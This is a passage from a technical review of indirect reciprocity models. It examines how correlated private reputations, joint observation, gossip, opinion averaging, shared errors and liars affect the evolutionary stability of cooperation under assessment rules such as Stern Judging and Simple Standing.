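α_B = (1 − h)[b(1 − 2μ) − c]

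Both have the sign of b(1 − 2μ) − c, which does not contain h_G, so agreement cannot make one positive and the other negative. Charlie approves of help whoever receives it, so knowing exactly what he thought of Bob would be of no use to Alice.

Agreement helps little under this rule. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's 2022 population, the correlation is 0.64 at μ = 0.1. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator there earns 2 on average, while an unconditional cooperator, whom 90% of observers approve of at any time, earns 3.5. Stern Judging would be comfortably stable at a much lower correlation.

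Someone who measures a high ρ in a rating system should therefore also check whether its users excuse, or even reward, refusing to help someone with a bad record. If users count every refusal against the person who refuses, the system gives them no reason to discriminate between good and bad records, however closely they agree on who has which.

### Deviants who judge differently

The negative result for independent opinions covers all deviants, but the positive result for correlated opinions is narrower because Murase and Hilbe assume that Alice uses the same assessment rule as the residents and differs only in how she acts on her opinions. This assumption does not limit the result under public assessment, because everyone shares the same reputations and, as Murase and Hilbe explain in their 2023 paper, rare deviants do not influence them. Under private assessment, a different rule gives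 Alice different opinions of the people she meets, and so changes whom she helps.

According to the formulas, when both conditions hold, Alice earns more the better her opinions match those of the residents. A deviant might therefore be able to invade if its rule predicted the residents' opinions better than their own rule does. Murase and Hilbe acknowledge this possibility and conclude that correlated opinions are crucial for stability but not sufficient.

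Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, considered all 16 rules that judge a donor by the act and the observer's opinion of the recipient. They tested whether a population using each rule could resist rare users of any other. All players chose to help only recipients they considered good, and everyone saw every act but judged it separately. Only three rules could be evolutionarily stable. One considers everybody bad, so its users hardly ever help, and it is stable whatever the benefit or error rate. Shunning is stable in a narrow range, with a cooperation rate of about μ when errors are rare. Simple Standing is the only one with substantial cooperation, and it is stable between a lower and an upper limit on the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c.

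Below the lower limit, the successful invaders use Image Scoring. The α conditions cannot detect them because they discriminate as the residents do and differ only in their judgements. Above the upper limit, the invaders use a rule that assigns everybody a good reputation. They still misjudge a proportion μ of people as bad and refuse to help them. These refusals mostly hurt their own reputations, so they invade less easily than unconditional cooperators, who help without judging anyone. Testing only one of these two generous types can therefore give the wrong upper limit for the other.

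A norm can also be stable but rarely become established. Simple Standing did badly in the 2018 simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference from their own result to the criteria used. They asked whether rare deviants earn more than residents in a very large population, whereas the simulations depended on the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over a small population.

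### Mixtures of strategies

The instability theorem assumes at most two strategies in the population, the residents' and the deviants', so it does not rule out stable cooperation with three or more. Earlier studies of independent observation found a candidate, a mixture of Simple Standing discriminators and unconditional cooperators that resists defectors.

Unconditional cooperators can invade a pure Simple Standing population, as the first table implies (3.9 against 3.5). But each one who replaces a discriminator leaves one fewer person whose help depends on reputation, so a good reputation becomes less valuable. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, the advantage of helping everyone disappears when unconditional cooperators make up nearly four-fifths of the population. Above that share, discriminators earn more and recover.

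A mixture of unconditional cooperators and discriminators also produces some correlation by itself, because the cooperators have slightly better reputations. The effect is tiny here, and a rare defector earns almost as much as everyone else. Murase and Hilbe leave open whether the mixture could survive a wider range of invaders, such as players who help at random.

They also note that other mechanisms, such as a population divided into groups, might sustain cooperation even if opinions are uncorrelated. The test does not account for the time or money people may have to spend to learn what others think. A player who doesn't spend it may do better than one who does, even where both conditions hold.

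### Punishment and common belief

Research on punishment has reached a related conclusion. In *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) study when players in a coordination game, where each wants to do what the others do, can switch from their usual behaviour if circumstances change. Murase and Hilbe apply this result to sanctions, asking whether people who normally leave each other alone can act together against someone who breaks a norm.

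Suppose two people can each sanction an offender or ignore him. Each gets 3 if both sanction, while a person who sanctions alone gets −2. A person who ignores the offence gets 2 whatever the other does. Sanctioning is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks the other will sanction with a probability of more than 0.8. Someone who is sure of the offence must also expect the other to be sure of it. The other faces the same problem, so each must also expect the other to expect this, and so on without end.

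Dalkiran and colleagues show that the requirement is a "common p-belief", a weaker form of common knowledge that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced. An event is a common p-belief if everyone believes with probability at least p that it happened, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone believes this, and so on. The payoffs determine p, which is 0.8 in the example. An announcement that each person independently has a 90% chance of hearing would meet the requirement if both hear it. An equilibrium in which the players switch exists if and only if they have a common p-belief.

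Private knowledge of the same fact may be useless by comparison, even if it is widespread and nearly exact. In another of their examples, most researchers in a field can see that a celebrated colleague's work is worthless, and each has a slightly inaccurate estimate of how many others can see it too. If withdrawing their respect is safe only when enough of them do it together, they cannot use a cut-off in these private estimates to decide when to do it, however small the errors. They can use a cut-off if everyone knows the exact number.

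In both theories, an individual who acts on a private opinion is worse off if others don't share it. But the α conditions are much weaker. Alice needs only a high enough probability that Charlie shares her opinion of Bob. What Charlie believes about her opinion doesn't matter, because he judges her by a fixed rule without trying to anticipate what others will do. That is why Stern Judging can be stable when observers disagree 44% of the time, whereas two people deciding whether to confront an offender may need near certainty about each other.

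People do not always wait for that certainty. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (*The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, 2020) ran three experiments with 802 participants in a game where only common knowledge made coordination safe. Participants tried to coordinate even when they had only the shallowest level of shared knowledge and failure carried heavy penalties.

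## Letting several observers witness the same act

The simplest way to correlate people's opinions is to let them see the same acts, since this requires no conversation or institution. But it is unreliable, because two people who watch Alice refuse to help Bob will judge her differently if they disagree about Bob. The assessment rule determines whether watching the same act brings their opinions closer.

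### Choosing who sees each act

Under solitary observation, one randomly chosen outsider sees each act. Under simultaneous observation, each outsider sees a given act with observation probability q, so several people may judge the same act. If q = 1, every outsider sees every act.

Solitary observation suits favours between strangers in a large city, where at most a passer-by notices. An intermediate q suits a village or a workplace, where people see some of what others do. Setting q = 1 suits a small crew, or a website that publishes a log of every transaction and leaves users to judge them. This is still not public assessment, because users may judge the same record differently. Krellner and Han doubt that full observation is possible in natural groups, since people have limited attention even when every act is public.

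In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, one game runs as follows:

1. Draw a donor and a recipient at random.
2. The donor helps or refuses, according to his own opinion of the recipient.
3. Each of the other players sees the act with probability q. For solitary observation, pick one observer at random instead.
4. Each witness applies the assessment rule to the act and to his own opinion of the recipient, reverses the verdict with probability μ, and replaces his old opinion of the donor.
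5. Everyone else keeps his old opinion.

A modeller must also decide whether the donor and the recipient count as witnesses. Hilbe and colleagues include them in their 2018 model, but Krellner and Han exclude them. A donor judges himself by the same opinion of the recipient that guided his act, so he tends to think better of himself than others do. When he is later a recipient, he judges donors by this high opinion of himself. The bias hardly matters with 98 other witnesses, but with only one other witness, the donor and recipient would supply two of the three judgements.

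The size of the audience also affects how quickly opinions change. In a population of 100, each player has an opinion of 99 others, so there are 9,900 opinions in all. Updating them all takes about 100 games if everyone watches each game, but about 9,900 if only one player does. A simulation with one observer per act therefore has to run much longer before anyone measures h and h_G, and opinions in a real group would stay out of date for longer.

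Isamu Okada and colleagues used solitary observation in a 2018 model. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call this assumption extreme, but explain that it makes different observers' opinions of the same person independent, so there is no need to calculate how those opinions are related.

This makes exhaustive searches possible. Perret, Krellner and Han, in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), tested 258 strategies against one another, including some that take account of the observer's earlier opinion of the donor. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted all others for at least some ratios of benefit to cost. This held whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start.

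However, everyone in these error-free populations ends up considering everyone else good. Discriminators then never refuse to help one another, so an unconditional cooperator earns exactly what they do. Perret and colleagues count this tie as successful resistance. When they added errors, only unconditional defection remained stable, in line with the theorem about independent opinions.

### How witnesses of one act come to disagree

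At the other extreme, everyone watches and each witness makes his own errors. Let g be the share of the population that considers the recipient good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate what share will consider the donor good after he acts.

Under Stern Judging, if the donor helps, observers who like the recipient approve and the others disapprove, apart from errors. If a share g of observers like the recipient and each observer errs with probability μ, the share who approve of the donor is g(1 − μ) + (1 − g)μ. If he refuses, the two groups swap verdicts. In both cases, the donor's share is 1 − 2μ times as far from one half as the recipient's was.

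With μ = 0.02 this factor is 0.96. Suppose a donor meets a recipient whom everybody likes, a second donor then meets the first, and so on. After ten such steps, 83% of people share the same opinion of the latest donor, and after forty steps only 60% do. Nothing under this rule moves a reputation away from one half, so every reputation ends up there and ρ is 0.

Under Simple Standing, a donor who helps has a new share of 1 − μ regardless of g, so each act of help removes any earlier disagreement about him. Refusals still pass disagreement on, but they are rare. If errors are also rare, h and h_G follow from the three groups of people described earlier:

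- Most people last acted by helping, and a share 1 − μ of the population approves of them.
- In a share μ of games, a donor makes Alice's mistake and refuses someone well liked. Only about 2μ of the population still approves of him.
- When donors meet one of these outcasts, they usually refuse too. Nearly everyone approves, which leaves them with a share of about 1 − 3μ.

The last two groups each make up a share μ of the population. Ignoring terms in μ², the mean share is h = 1 − 2μ and the mean square is 1 − 3μ. Dividing the mean square by the mean gives h_G = 1 − μ, so ρ = μ/(2μ), or one half.

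Under Image Scoring, half the players have a share of 1 − μ and the other half a share of μ, so h = 0.5, h_G = (1 − μ)² + μ² and ρ = (1 − 2μ)².

The table gives the values for μ = 0.02 when everyone watches.

| Assessment rule | h | h_G | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Simple Standing | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0 |

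Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's 2023 study of all 16 rules found that under four of them, including Stern Judging, everybody ends up with the approval of half the population. Under these four rules, the verdict depends on the recipient's reputation whether the donor helps or refuses. Joint observation can't correlate opinions under them, because that requires everyone to judge at least one of the two acts the same way, whatever they think of the recipient.

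Even that may not be enough. Under Shunning, everyone condemns a refusal, but nearly everyone refuses, so people's reputations are almost equally bad and ρ is close to zero.

### How agreement depends on the rule

Krellner and Han examined a much larger set of rules, in which observers could also ignore an act and keep their old opinion. They simulated 171 strategies, each in a population of 100 where everyone used it, with misperception rates from 0 to 40%. When everyone always helped or always refused, agreement was practically at chance level, even with full observation. When everyone helped only those they considered good, agreement exceeded chance by at least 0.05 in about a quarter of cases. In some of these cases, agreement was nearly complete even though the average reputation was 0.5.

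They explain that players with the same strategy can acquire different reputations only if some happen to help while others refuse, which never occurs in a population of unconditional cooperators.

The effect of more agreement on reputations depends on the rule observers use to judge donors. In Krellner and Han's model, more agreement tends to raise reputations under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, makes no difference under Image Scoring, and lowers them under a rule called GKGB. Under GKGB, observers approve of anything a donor does to a good recipient, condemn a donor who refuses to help a bad one, and keep their old opinion of a donor who helps a bad one. A discriminator refuses to help people he considers bad, so observers who also consider the recipient bad condemn him, while those who consider the recipient good approve. Adding a channel for sharing opinions to a system with such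 a rule will therefore make cooperation worse.

These results also show that a formula for solitary observation can be badly wrong when many observers witness the same act. At full observation, allowing agreement to vary made the predicted average reputation more accurate by more than 0.01 in 24% of the cases with conditional strategies. The largest improvement was about 0.5, half the scale.

### When only some people watch

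The correlation falls quickly as the audience shrinks, at a rate that can be calculated for Image Scoring. Each observer judges Bob by the last of Bob's acts they saw. If Charlie and Alice last saw the same act, the correlation between their opinions is (1 − 2μ)². If they last saw different acts, it is zero in a large population, because whether Bob helps one random recipient is unrelated to whether he helps the next.

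Going back through Bob's acts, consider the most recent one that at least one of them saw. Both saw it with probability q², and exactly one of them did with probability 2q(1 − q). The chance that both saw it, given that at least one did, is q/(2 − q), so

ρ = (1 − 2μ)² × q/(2 − q)

With μ = 0.02, the correlation is 0.92 if everyone watches (q = 1), 0.55 if q = 0.75, 0.31 if q = 0.5 and 0.13 if q = 0.25. In a population of 100 with an average of one witness per act, it is about 0.005. Going from a full audience to half of one cuts the correlation by two-thirds, because people who missed an act go on judging Bob by an older one.

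For rules that consider the recipient, Murase and Hilbe had no exact solution between the two extremes, so they used simulations. Krellner and Han found the same pattern across their conditional strategies at q = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Agreement declined steadily but stayed well above chance for some strategies, and it fell almost to chance only with a single observer.

### Why Simple Standing needs a low benefit

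Simple Standing is the only cooperative rule that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found to be stable when everyone watches, and its users can still recognise a defector. With μ = 0.02, they consider one another good 96% of the time and a rare defector good only 6% of the time. Stern Judging users consider one another good half the time, and a rare defector just as often.

The remaining threat comes from unconditional cooperators. Suppose Alice considers Bob bad. If errors are rare, it is about equally likely that Bob is one of the few people whom nearly everyone considers bad or that Alice has misjudged someone whom nearly everyone considers good. Refusing to help Bob does Alice no harm in the first case, but in the second she loses her good reputation and, with it, a benefit of about b before she next acts as a donor.

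Helping Bob costs c and saves her b/2 on average, so she should help him if b/c is above 2. Murase and Hilbe's α conditions give the same upper limit and a lower limit of about 1, below which players do better by defecting. With μ = 0.02, the limits are about 1.06 and 2.01.

The table shows what different players earn in such a population, for one turn as donor and one as recipient, with c = 1.

| Player | b = 1.5 | b = 5 |
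|---|---|---|
| Discriminates, like the residents | 0.48 | 3.84 |
| Always helps | 0.47 | 3.90 |
| Helps at random, as often as residents do | 0.45 | 3.76 |
| Never helps | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Under joint observation, people who help at random earn less than residents, instead of earning the same as they do under solitary observation. But residents can resist unconditional cooperators only when the benefit of help is less than about twice its cost, the range in which cooperation brings the smallest gains.

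Fujimoto and Ohtsuki give different limits, 1.92 and 4.38 at μ = 0.1, because the invaders at their upper limit approve of everybody but still refuse to help some people by mistake. These refusals damage the invaders' reputations about as much as the residents' mistakes damage theirs. The invaders also help the few people whom everyone considers bad. This costs them c each time and earns them nothing, because Simple Standing users would also have approved of a refusal.

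As errors become rarer, this rule therefore needs a higher benefit to invade. Repeating the calculation with μ = 0.02 gives a range of about 1.13 to 13.6. Where members can help everyone without looking at ratings, the relevant upper limit is still about 2.

A rule between Simple Standing and Stern Judging widens the range. Murase and Hilbe simulated observers who approve of help to a bad recipient with some probability, which is 1 under Simple Standing and 0 under Stern Judging. At a probability of one half, about 90% of opinions are still good. Helping a bad recipient now risks disapproval, so unconditional cooperators do less well, and with h = 0.9 the α conditions hold up to a b/c of roughly 3. The range narrows as q falls and disappears as the model approaches solitary observation.

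### Errors that all witnesses share

So far each witness has made mistakes independently, but all the witnesses can also make the same mistake at once. For example, Alice might hand Bob money out of sight, so that everyone thinks she refused him. Let s be the probability that every witness sees the opposite of what the donor did. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model includes an error that affects opinions in the same way, in which the donor accidentally does the opposite of what he intended and every witness sees the act correctly. The payoffs differ, because Bob still receives the money when the witnesses are mistaken about what Alice did.

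Under Image Scoring, shared errors have no effect on h or ρ. Such an error changes which players have good reputations, but not how many do or how many witnesses dissent.

Under Simple Standing, shared errors make opinions worse on average and more strongly correlated. If both kinds of error are rare, witnesses' own mistakes account for a share μ of all opinions being bad, and near-unanimous condemnation accounts for a further μ + s. This gives h = 1 − 2μ − s and

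ρ = (μ + s)/(2μ + s)

The formula is only roughly accurate at larger error rates. With μ = 0.02 and s = 0.1, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's full solution gives h = 0.88 and ρ = 0.76, compared with 0.96 and 0.46 when there are no shared errors.

These extra errors can stabilise cooperation. With b = 5 and c = 1, residents earn 3.50 and an unconditional cooperator earns 3.48, whereas without shared errors the unconditional cooperator earned more. When Alice considers Bob bad, it is now much more likely that everyone else does too, so she has less reason to help him as a precaution. But residents earn about 0.34 less than before, and many of the people they refuse to help did nothing wrong.

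The difference between shared and individual errors is greatest under Stern Judging. If the witnesses start in full agreement and make only shared errors, they stay in agreement and a fraction 1 − s of opinions is good. If they make any individual errors, ρ eventually falls to zero and half of all opinions are bad. Shared errors in one game out of ten therefore produce far fewer bad opinions than a 2% chance that each witness makes a separate mistake.

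The same holds for mistakes in the verdict itself. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) calculate what happens if one representative judges each act and everyone with the same rule copies the verdict, including any error. With errors in 2% of verdicts, 98% of opinions are good under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging. When witnesses judge separately, the share is 96% under Simple Standing and 50% under Stern Judging.

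A high correlation therefore does not show that witnesses are accurate. Asking several of them about the same act reveals the errors they make separately, but finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the audience, such as a payment record.

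## Letting observers exchange opinions through gossip

Gossip can correlate opinions under any assessment rule, even Stern Judging, where watching the same acts cannot, because a person who adopts someone else's opinion of Bob agrees with them about Bob. Kawakatsu and colleagues worked out how much agreement a given amount of gossip produces and how much of it stable cooperation requires.

### A period of observation and gossip

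In their model people alternate between observing and talking. One period runs as follows:

1. Each player meets every other player once as donor and helps or refuses according to his strategy.
2. Each observer picks one of a donor's games at random, judges it by his own opinion of that recipient, and errs with probability μ. He does this for every donor, and the new verdicts replace all his old opinions.
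3. People gossip about everyone, and the next period begins.

Two observers usually pick different games in step 2, so if everyone is a discriminator, their new opinions of the donor are independent, as under solitary observation. Gossip has to make their opinions correlated again in every period.

Strategies change more slowly than opinions. In simulations with 100 players, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin let opinions settle for 100 periods. Then, in each period, one random player could copy another's strategy, and was more likely to if the other had earned more.

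Step 3 can take two forms. In each of the T rounds of peer-to-peer gossip, everyone picks a random member of the population and adopts that person's current view of Bob. With a single source, one random person is the source for the whole period, and each observer adopts the source's view of Bob with probability Q and otherwise keeps his own. Both processes run separately for each person being discussed.

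### Why disagreement shrinks

Suppose Charlie and Alice each pick a peer to copy. With probability 1/N they pick the same one, and then they agree about Bob. Otherwise they take over the views of two different people, who disagree as often as any two people did before the round. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by

(1 − 1/N)^T ≈ e^(−T/N) = e^(−τ)

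The gossip duration τ is the number of rounds T divided by the population size N, so in a population of 100, τ = 1 means 100 rounds. Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common because each generation draws its parents at random. In an infinite population, two people would never copy the same peer, so no finite number of rounds would produce any agreement.

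With a single source, Charlie and Alice both consult it with probability Q², and then they agree. If only Charlie does, he exchanges his own observation for the source's, which is just as independent of Alice's. Disagreement therefore falls by a factor of 1 − Q², and the two forms of gossip produce the same agreement when

τ = −ln(1 − Q²)

For a given h, the probability of disagreement is proportional to 1 − ρ. Discriminators' opinions are independent before they talk, so afterwards

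ρ = 1 − e^(−τ) = Q²

Murase and Hilbe write the same relation as 1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ). If opinions have a correlation ρ₀ before anyone talks, gossip removes the same fraction of the remaining disagreement, so ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)e^(−τ). In the earlier population of half cooperators and half defectors, ρ was 0.64 without any coordination. Gossip with τ = 1 would raise it to 0.87.

### Copying is not voting

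If 70% of people consider Bob good, someone who copies a randomly chosen peer has a 70% chance of copying a good opinion of him. Gossip therefore changes how much people agree about Bob, while the expected share who consider him good stays at 70% after a round of copying.

However, the actual share drifts from round to round until everyone holds the same opinion. If 70% of people consider Bob good at the start, long gossip leads to a 70% chance that everyone considers him good and a 30% chance that everyone considers him bad. People who copy at random don't pool what they know, so endless gossip amounts to public assessment by one randomly chosen observer.

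The two forms of gossip give any pair of observers the same chance of agreeing, which is all that the α conditions need, but they differ for larger groups. Suppose half the population approves of Bob. After peer-to-peer gossip with τ = 1, there is about a 45% chance that everyone has the same opinion of him. After gossip from a single source with the matching Q of 0.80, either about 90% or about 10% of people approve of him. A poll of several observers would therefore have a different distribution of split votes in the two cases.

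### How much gossip Stern Judging needs

Gossip raises the average opinion h over several periods under Stern Judging because observers disagree with donors about the recipient less often. An observer who disagrees in either direction judges the donor bad, so when nearly all opinions are good, each bad opinion leads to about 2e^(−τ) new ones in the next period. This number is below one when τ is above ln 2 (about 0.69), and bad opinions then die out except for those that new errors create. Below that value, bad opinions multiply until h settles near ½e^τ, if errors are rare.

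Stability requires less gossip than this. With x = b/c and no errors in carrying out an intended gift, the critical duration is

τ* = ln{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × x/(x − 1/(1 − 2μ))}

provided that x is above 1/(1 − 2μ). Below that ratio even complete agreement would not make cooperation worthwhile. It is easier to take h and h_G at the stability threshold and calculate τ* = ln[(1 − h)/(1 − h_G)]. For b/c = 5 and μ = 0.02 these were 0.557 and 0.604, so τ* is about 0.11 and the matching Q about 0.33. In their own figures, Kawakatsu and colleagues also let 2% of intended gifts fail, which raises τ* to about 0.12.

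The table continues this case. Its last column, calculated from the model's equations, gives the share of discriminators needed at the start to displace defectors when the population has only these two strategies.

| τ | Q | ρ | Cooperation rate | Starting share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | defectors always win |
| 0.113 | 0.33 | 0.107 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 72% | 48% |
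| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 94% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 97% | 23% |

A population with just enough gossip to keep cooperation stable can keep out a rare defector but could hardly have become cooperative to begin with. Even with more gossip, a population of defectors remains stable, so the outcome depends on the strategies the population starts with. Kawakatsu and colleagues show six simulated runs without gossip, and all of them ended in defection.

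For Stern Judging, a convenient rule of thumb is that the minimum correlation τ* is about c/(2b), the value it approaches as the assessment error rate μ falls toward zero. For b/c = 5, this gives 0.10, while the exact value at μ = 0.02 is 0.107. More errors raise the threshold only moderately, to 0.15 at μ = 0.1.

For other rules, the amount of gossip needed depends on the invader. Kawakatsu and colleagues compared Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning against defectors alone and found that Simple Standing needs the least gossip and Shunning the most. With b/c = 5 and μ = 0.02, Simple Standing needs none. But to keep out unconditional cooperators as well, it needs a correlation of 0.79, which takes a τ of about 1.5 or a Q of about 0.89. Shunning resists defectors once τ reaches 0.21, where its users help each other 2.5% of the time.

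### Counting the conversations

In a population of 100, the critical duration for Stern Judging is about 11 rounds of peer-to-peer gossip. Each round has 100 consultations about each person, so this takes roughly 1,100 consultations per person discussed in each period, compared with about 33 when gossip comes from a single source. Over the whole population, peer-to-peer gossip requires about 113,000 consultations in a period with 9,900 games, or more than eleven per game. A single source requires about 3,300, or one for every three games. Reaching 94% cooperation takes 10,000 consultations about each person with peer-to-peer gossip and 80 with a single source.

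Gossip between peers therefore takes far more effort than consulting a single source to reach the same level of agreement. Two peers are certain to agree only when their opinions trace back, through a chain of copying, to the same original observer, which takes a long time in a large group. Everyone who consults a single source shares the same observer immediately.

The gap also widens as the population grows. Among 1,000 people, the same τ* requires 113,000 peer consultations about each person, but a single source still has to answer only a third of the population. A single source requires fewer consultations because people rely on one person, but that person's lies would reach everyone who asked.

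The count also depends on whether people copy simultaneously or one at a time. The figure of 1,100 assumes rounds in which everyone copies simultaneously. In Murase and Hilbe's version, one random person at a time copies another's view of a third, and a gossip phase consists of τN³/2 such events. At τ*, that is roughly 565 events about each person. Half as many are needed because Charlie can copy Alice directly or Alice can copy Charlie, whereas in a simultaneous round the two agree for certain only if they copy the same peer. Mixing up the two schemes in a simulation makes τ wrong by a factor of two.

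Even the lower figure is a lot of gossip for 56% cooperation. The model fixes the amount of gossip in advance and assumes that gossiping doesn't lower anyone's payoff. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open whether people would choose to gossip this much if it did.

### Errors in passing opinions on

People may also garble what they pass on. Let u be the probability that a good opinion turns bad when someone copies it, and v the probability that a bad one turns good. The relevant measure is the scaled noise w = N(u + v), where N is the population size, because opinions are copied more times in a larger population. With 100 people and a 1% error in each direction, w is 2.

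Gossip now shifts the average opinion as well. If a share r of people considers Bob good beforehand, the expected share afterwards is

s + (r − s)e^(−wτ), where s = v/(u + v)

When s = ½, errors in both directions are equally likely, and two observers still disagree with probability w/(1 + 2w) even after endless gossip. This probability is 25% for w = 0.5 and 40% for w = 2. Accordingly, Kawakatsu and colleagues find that with random noise, stability requires longer gossip and a higher minimum benefit.

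These results do not apply when people consult a single source, because each opinion they adopt has then been copied only once. At τ*, an opinion in a population of 100 has been copied about 11 times. If each copy has a 1% chance of reversing the opinion, whether it is good or bad, about 10% of opinions end up the opposite of the original observer's. If a third of people consult a source instead, the same error rate reverses about 0.3% of opinions.

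Kawakatsu and colleagues then held the total noise fixed and varied its direction. Under Stern Judging with w = 0.5, the critical duration fell steadily as errors shifted from turning good opinions bad to turning bad ones good. With w = 2 or 3.5, a slight negative bias made cooperation harder to stabilise, but a strong one made it easier, in some cases easier than with no noise at all. They explain that people agree sooner when nearly all errors go in the same direction, even if the shared opinion is unfavourable. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, a more negative bias always increased the amount of gossip needed to keep out defectors.

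Some of these results have a problem, because donors in the simulations act on the opinions they hold after gossip, but the published payoffs appear to use reputations from before it. Without noise, the average reputation is the same before and after gossip, so the choice makes no difference. But with random noise and endless gossip, half the population ends up approving of each player regardless of what that player did, so no benefit could be large enough to make helping worthwhile. Kawakatsu and colleagues nevertheless report a finite minimum benefit for that case.

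Repeating the calculation with opinions from after gossip throughout, for b/c = 5, μ = 0.02 and w = 2, gives a different picture:

- With random noise, no amount of peer-to-peer gossip stabilises Stern Judging. The benefit would have to be nearly eight times the cost.
- If all errors turn good opinions bad, cooperation is never stable either. People come to agree that nearly everyone is bad, and Stern Judging then approves of defectors for refusing to help.
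- If all errors turn bad opinions good, the critical duration falls to about 0.06, which supports the original finding. But above a τ of about 0.8 gossip clears the names of defectors too, and they can invade.

For someone building a reputation system, the benefit of positive bias therefore looks real but limited, and that of negative bias doubtful.

### Averaging opinions instead of copying them

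Random copying wastes information because anyone who adopts another person's opinion discards his own. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, let observers average their opinions instead. Opinions in their model range from 0 to 1. Help is also graded, so a donor who bears half the cost gives half the benefit. After observing, each person replaces his opinion of Bob with a weighted average of his own view, with weight θ, and the population's mean, with weight 1 − θ.

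Each such step leaves the mean opinion unchanged and multiplies the difference between any two observers' opinions by θ, so after L steps the difference is θ^L times its original size. Unlike e^(−τ), this factor does not depend on whom people happen to copy, and the process has no random drift. If 2% of observers wrongly consider Bob bad and the rest consider him good, copying ends with a 2% chance that everyone considers him bad, whereas averaging gives him a reputation of 0.98.

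The general version allows any table of weights that people give one another. Observers reach a common opinion if the weights each person gives add up to 1 and everyone's views can reach everyone else. Mun and colleagues state that consensus also requires the weights each person receives to add up to 1, but that condition instead makes everyone equally influential, so that the consensus is the plain average of their opinions.

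Mun and colleagues translated the leading eight rules into graded form and found that four of them keep cooperation stable against small errors, though one is only neutrally stable. All four, including Simple Standing, approve when a good person helps a bad one. Under Stern Judging, however, opinions settle at 0.5 with or without averaging. If observers copied opinions instead, complete agreement would give 98% cooperation under the same rule.

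The difference comes from how the rules rate partial help. Suppose everyone rates everyone else at 0.9, so donors give 90% of full help. If m is the shared opinion, graded Stern Judging rates such a donor at 1 − 2m + 2m², which is 0.82, and over the next three rounds the shared opinion falls to 0.70, 0.58 and 0.51. Graded Simple Standing rates the same donor at 1 − m + m², or 0.91, so opinions slowly recover. When opinions can only be good or bad, people who agree about a recipient either help him fully or refuse outright, and Stern Judging rates both actions as good. The graded version lowers a donor's rating for partial help even when everyone agrees about the recipient. A designer who replaces good and bad labels with an average rating therefore has to test the assessment rule again.

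Averaging also takes a lot of communication. For 100 people to average their opinions of Bob in one step, each must learn the opinions of the other 99, which takes 9,900 exchanges unless someone collects the opinions and publishes the mean.

Averaging opinions also weakens selection against people who judge differently. Mun and colleagues considered rare deviants whose assessment rule differs slightly from that of the residents. Without averaging, under Simple Standing and two of the other stable rules, these deviants earn less than residents whenever the benefit of cooperation exceeds its cost. When everyone's opinion has equal weight in the average, the residents' views outweigh the deviants' own, so the deviants act on nearly the same opinions as everyone else and earn the same.

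In simulations of Simple Standing with 50 players, the five deviants who assessed others differently earned statistically the same payoffs as the rest. Deviants who acted differently on the shared opinions earned less. Full averaging therefore protects cooperation against people who refuse to help, but the assessment rule can still change by chance because nobody gains by applying it correctly.

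## Checking for false gossip and for gossip that stays within groups

Gossip, like an error that all witnesses share, can make everyone agree on something false. Suppose ten of 100 people are defectors, but false gossip has led everyone to believe that those ten are good and that ten helpful people are bad. Then h is 0.9 and ρ is 1, the same values as if everyone knew who the defectors were. An average over the whole population can also hide a split, because people may agree closely with their own circle and not at all with anyone outside it.

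### Who gains by lying about whom

Random errors in passing on opinions can hit anyone, whereas liars choose their targets. In the donation game, a lie about Bob pays only if it changes whether someone helps him and the liar has a stake in that:

- A defector who passes himself off as a cooperator receives b from every discriminator who believes him.
- Someone who shares Bob's income gains by praising him falsely.
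- Someone who shares Charlie's income may gain by blaming Bob falsely, because Charlie then refuses to help Bob and keeps the cost c.
- A rival gains by blaming Bob falsely if his own success depends on doing better than Bob.

*Nasty and Noble Notes*, a paper on self-serving gossip, describes the incentives for people who depend on the target of the gossip or on the listener. A lie meant to spare the listener, Charlie, from having to help can backfire. If only Charlie hears it, he refuses to help someone whom other people like, and they judge him to be bad under all four assessment rules. The lie helps him only if the people who judge him hear it too.

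Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that cooperation collapses when players can misrepresent reputations strategically. They object that models of indirect reciprocity generally assume reputations are honest and cost-free.

### Models with liars

*Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) simulates players who meet at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players choose at once whether to cooperate and each does better by defecting. Each of the 39 strategies combines a rule for playing, a rule for starting rumours and a rule for spreading them. Strategies in the ADVISOR group cooperate and start rumours about defectors. Those in the LIAR group defect and tell others that they are cooperative.

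Advisors can keep liars out even though a given pair seldom meets twice, but they fail if correct rumours seldom reach them and false ones spread quickly. Members of a group called CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR pass on a rumour only if it came from someone who has cooperated with them. This group resists liars even under those conditions, while cooperators who rely on their own past experience instead of rumours cannot.

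The filter works because a defector can pass it only by defecting less. It protects less against someone who cooperates with everyone but lies about rivals.

In *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism*, Seki and Nakamaru (2016) placed gossip sessions between rounds of the game. Frequent gossip favoured altruism when nobody started false stories, but an intermediate number of sessions worked better when the population included liars or biased gossipers.

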